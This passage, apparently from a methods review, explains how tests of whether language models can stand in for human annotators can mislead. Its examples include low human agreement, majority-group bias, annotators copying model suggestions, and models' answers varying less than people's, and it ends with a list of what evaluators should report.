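A system can pass any of the tests above and still be a poor judge. The annotators may hardly agree with one another. The system may follow only the largest group of annotators, repeat mistakes the annotators make, or have a small bias that would do little harm in one annotator but a great deal in a system that labels a million items.

### Random answers can pass when people barely agree

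Omar and colleagues simulated people with low agreement and a system that picks labels at random, then ran AltRA-Test:

| Agreement among people (alpha) | Runs in which random answers passed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | None |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 6% to 12% |
| Below 0.05 | 62% to 92% |

A system that always gave the most frequent label passed in at most 32% of runs, and only when alpha was near zero.

Random answers pass because, as agreement among people falls, the margin widens and random answers lower agreement by less. If people's alpha is 0.05, replacing one of three people with random labels lowers it by about 0.03, and the margin is 0.095. If alpha is 0.20, the drop is about 0.13 and the margin is 0.08. The drop and the margin are equal at an alpha of about 0.13. On any task below that level, random answers would pass given enough items, so collecting more data would make the problem worse.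 The researchers' advice to require an alpha of at least 0.2 leaves some room for error.

An evaluator can check for this by running the same test on random answers, and then on one answer repeated for every item. If either passes or comes close, the system's pass means little. The check is just as useful for the Alternative Annotator Test, where ties can let a poor system pass.

A threshold of 0.2 excludes fewer subjective tasks than we might expect. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used, 15 meet it, including those on moral judgements, persuasiveness, irony and the safety of chatbot conversations. The five below it are about the quality of synthetic speech and preferences between generated images, videos, voices and web pages. Excluding such preferences leaves a serious gap, because developers often rely on them to improve their systems. Both datasets in the study by He and colleagues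 also fall below 0.2, one of them only just.

A low alpha can mean that people's answers have nothing in common, or that they share a weak tendency which only a large panel would reveal. The reliability of the average of n people's answers is roughly

n × alpha ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × alpha)

For the preferences between videos, alpha was 0.04, but about 80 people judged each pair, so the reliability of their average is about 0.77. An evaluator can reasonably compare a system with that average or with the spread of answers. For the preferences between synthetic voices, alpha was 0.01 and 15 people judged each pair, so the reliability of their average is about 0.13, which is too low for any test based on those answers to show much about a system.

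### The system may follow only the largest group

Suppose that 80% of the pool belong to one group and 20% to another. Members of the same group always agree, and the two groups disagree on 40% of the items. Two people drawn at random then disagree on an average of 12.8% of the items (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 40%). A system that always sides with the larger group disagrees with a random person on only 8%, so it passes, even though it contradicts every member of the smaller group on 40% of the items. A system that always sides with the smaller group disagrees with a random person on 32% and fails.

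Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten annotators split into two groups, ranging from nine and one to five and five. A system that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when it made more errors than people. When one group was much larger, a system that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors than people.

An evaluator who knows which group each annotator belongs to can fix this by running the test separately in each group. Omar and colleagues did this with DICES, whose 123 raters fall into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. With their best prompts, four models passed on the whole pool: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma passed in all 13 groups. Gemini and Terra failed among Latinx raters, and Luna failed in that group and two others.

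The researchers conclude that the separate tests exposed a misalignment with one group. The evidence for this is weak. All the failures were narrow, and failing a non-inferiority test does not show that a system is worse. The groups also set different standards, as we can see by calculating the margin for each racial group and the drop that random labels would cause:

| Raters | Number | Alpha | Margin | Drop from random labels |
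|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 123 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.133 |
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.167 |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 0.18 | 0.082 | 0.120 |
| Asian | 26 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0.113 |
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.086 | 0.093 |

Latinx raters agreed with one another more than any other group did, so they were the hardest to match. A system that agreed equally well with every rater, with an alpha of 0.20, would lower agreement among Latinx raters by 0.033 and raise it among white raters by 0.040. Among white raters, random labels would miss the margin by only 0.007, so passing there is weak evidence that a system's judgements resemble human ones. Eight of the 13 groups have an alpha below the 0.2 that the researchers recommend.

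Testing more groups also makes it more likely that a system will fail in at least one. A system with a 95% chance of passing in each of the 13 groups would pass in all of them only 51% of the time if the results were independent, and somewhat more often in practice because the groups overlap. An evaluator who wants to name the groups in which the system passes needs to correct for multiple tests. No correction is needed to claim only that it passes in every group, because that claim already requires it to pass every test. Calderon and colleagues similarly advise correcting all the p-values together when a system is used in several domains, which would mean 15 p-values for five domains with three annotators each.

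A result from a small group may also not hold for similar people, and one of the DICES groups has only seven raters. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a language model's error rate differed between demographic groups in several datasets, and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for 21 tests. But some groups may have had as few as 30 annotations. If the model disagreed with people 30% of the time, its error rate in such a group would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the tests could miss a large difference. In another experiment, the same paper tries a sensible remedy, collecting more of the human annotations from the group where the model makes the most errors. Out of 200 human annotations, an average of 31.7 came from Black evaluators, compared with 22.9 under a standard method.

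A more basic objection is that people within a demographic group also disagree with one another. In DICES, alpha within the groups ranged from 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 for everyone, so raters who shared a demographic trait agreed hardly more than raters in general. Xu and Jurgens likewise warn against reading too much into group membership. When the same people judge every item, an evaluator could instead group them by how they answered half the items, then test the system within each group on the other half. These groups would reflect differences of opinion, whatever their source.

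### Giving minority opinions more weight

Sometimes only a person from the group a remark offends notices that it is offensive, and the rest of the panel outvotes them. For such cases, Calderon and colleagues suggest changing the Alternative Annotator Test to give more weight to items that even one person flagged, to annotators who are more sensitive to the problem or come from a minority, or to a particular answer such as "hate speech".

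Suppose an evaluator gives one person on a four-person panel a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1. The first person calls a remark toxic and the other three do not. The test holds out one of those three, and the system labels the remark toxic. Without weights, the system matches one of the remaining three people and the held-out person matches two, so the system loses. With weights, the system scores 3/5 and the held-out person 2/5, so the system wins.

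The weights also apply to the winning rate, so beating the first person alone would now give a rate of 3/6, which is enough to pass. The evaluator should therefore fix the weights before seeing any results and report the unweighted result too. Weights can also amplify mistakes, because a person who often disagrees with the panel may be careless rather than perceptive. Omar and colleagues make the related point that varied labels alone are not enough to tell a minority view from noise. Where group labels exist, testing each group separately is a more direct check.

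### No test against annotators can detect a mistake they share

If people and the system make the same mistake, the mistake counts as agreement. Every test in the earlier sections has this weakness, and neither more items nor more annotators from the same pool will remove it.

Annotators who see the system's answers first can repeat its mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes of excerpts from community conversations. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. People readily adopted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. Language models scored significantly better against these labels than against labels from people who had worked alone.

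The usual safeguards would not have caught this, because the suggestions made people more confident and did not significantly change the share of control questions they failed. Some suggestions may have corrected real oversights, but even then the labels were no longer independent of the model.

If people copy the system's answers even some of the time, the result can reverse. Suppose a pool of people splits 60 to 40 on every item, and the contrarian system always gives the minority answer. If people see its answer first and copy it 30% of the time, they will give that answer 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. The system then agrees with a random person 58% of the time, while two people agree with each other only 51% of the time. With enough items, the worst system in the earlier example would beat the people it is compared with, so annotators should never see the system's answers before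 giving their own.

People can also share a reaction that is not really an opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes answer questions they have no view on, so their answers depend on the wording. Agreement with such answers is meaningless, and training a model on them spreads the problem. The paper recommends checking whether answers change with the framing. An evaluator could, for example, swap the order of two chatbot replies for a random half of the annotators and for the system. If both prefer whichever reply comes first, their agreement is not evidence that they judge the content of the replies alike.

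Other outside evidence depends on the task:

- Where a fact exists, the evaluator can compare both the system and the people with it, using a later diagnosis or a documented event. In the CIFAR-10H check described earlier, the image labels played this role.
- A second pool with different training or experience may not make the same mistakes. Specialists could judge a sample of the items that general doctors labelled, or speakers of a dialect could judge remarks written in it.
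- The evaluator can change a detail that should not matter, such as a name, and see whether the system's answers or people's answers change.
- The evaluator can test the system on material made to have a known property. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, had language models judge emotional support conversations. They checked the scores on artificial models with designed behaviour, and 13 of 16 predictions held.

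Huang and colleagues also rely on agreement among judges from five model families. This is weaker evidence because different language models can make the same errors, and the 32 models that Li and colleagues studied tended to do so. On a pure question of taste, no outside fact could show that people's considered opinion is mistaken, so the evaluator can look only for misreadings, inattention and effects of presentation.

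### A small bias adds up when one system does all the work

Suppose annotators differ in how readily they call comments toxic, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If 200 of them share a million comments equally, their differences largely cancel out. The overall rate of "toxic" labels will typically be within about 0.7 points (7,000 comments) of the average for the pool they were drawn from. Now suppose one system labels all million comments and is 5 points stricter than the average person. About six in ten people differ from the average by more than that, so the system looks ordinary as an annotator. But its bias applies to all the comments, so it adds 50,000 "toxic" labels.

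The tests on panels are poorly suited to finding this bias because they measure how often the system agrees with people, not the direction in which it differs. They can also pass a system on too few items. If the system and a person disagree on 20% of items, a test with 100 items can estimate the difference between their rates of "toxic" labels only to within about 9 points either way. Estimating it to within 2 points would take about 1,900 items, each judged by a different person.

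A system that always gives the majority answer also changes what happens to contested items. If 60% of moderators would remove a certain kind of joke, a randomly chosen moderator would leave it up 40% of the time. The system removes it every time, on every website that uses the system. The minority's view no longer has any effect, though some people would call the added consistency an improvement.

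Several recent studies have found that models' answers vary less than people's. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area, based on each person's background and answers from 2025. They registered the model's predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them, so the model could not have memorised the results. It ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, though the correlation between two random halves of the real respondents was 0.98. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance of the simulated answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people. The model's low temperature setting of 0.3 may explain part of this gap. Training the model on earlier survey answers helped it identify which questions would divide people most,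 but it still underestimated how much people's answers would differ.

Adding randomness does not solve the problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and real respondents using three model families and three surveys. The simulated people were too consistent, with answers to unrelated questions 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Members of the same political party were also too much alike, with party explaining 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real people. A higher temperature weakened the correlations, but only by making each simulated person answer more randomly. Asking each one the same questions twice reveals this, because random answers change more than real opinions do.

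The same uniformity appears in other kinds of data. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated psychiatric patients differed less from one another than real people with the same total questionnaire score. A system for assessing patients that does well on such simulations could still be unprepared for the variety in a clinic. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) studied a task in which annotators label the kinds of situation a text describes. People and the model made about the same number of annotations per document (129 and 126), but people used 68 different categories on average and the model used 53.

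Low variety is an advantage when the evaluator needs only an average. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) had GPT models estimate how a demographic group would rate the toxicity of comments. For women's ratings, one answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. This is a good reason to use a model when the budget allows only one or two people per item. But recruiting more people would keep reducing the error, while asking the model again would not remove its bias.

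To limit the harm at scale, an evaluator can keep sending a random sample of items to people after the system is in use, and compare how often people and the system give each answer. People can also replace the system on the items most likely to be contested. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that disagreement between language models helps identify these items, because crowdworkers were more divided on the texts that divided the models. Having people edit the system's answers is less reliable. In the study of situation labels, people who edited the model's annotations used at least as many categories as people working alone, but Schroeder and colleagues' annotators tended to accept the model's suggestions.

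### What to report beside the verdict

- Who the annotators were, how the evaluator recruited them, and whether they saw any of the system's answers first.
- How many items and annotators the test used, and how many models and prompts the evaluator tried before choosing one.
- How far people agreed with one another, with a confidence interval.
- The margin, the reason for it, and whether the evaluator fixed it before seeing the data.
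- The size of the difference between the system and people, with its interval, as well as whether the system passed.
- How random answers, a constant answer and another person would do on the same test.
- The result for each group, with its number of annotators and their agreement, and a list of the groups that were too small to test.
- How often the system and people give each answer, and whether the system's answers vary as much as people's.
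- Any comparison with outside evidence, especially on items where people were unanimous.
- How many items the system will judge in use, and what will happen to the contested ones.
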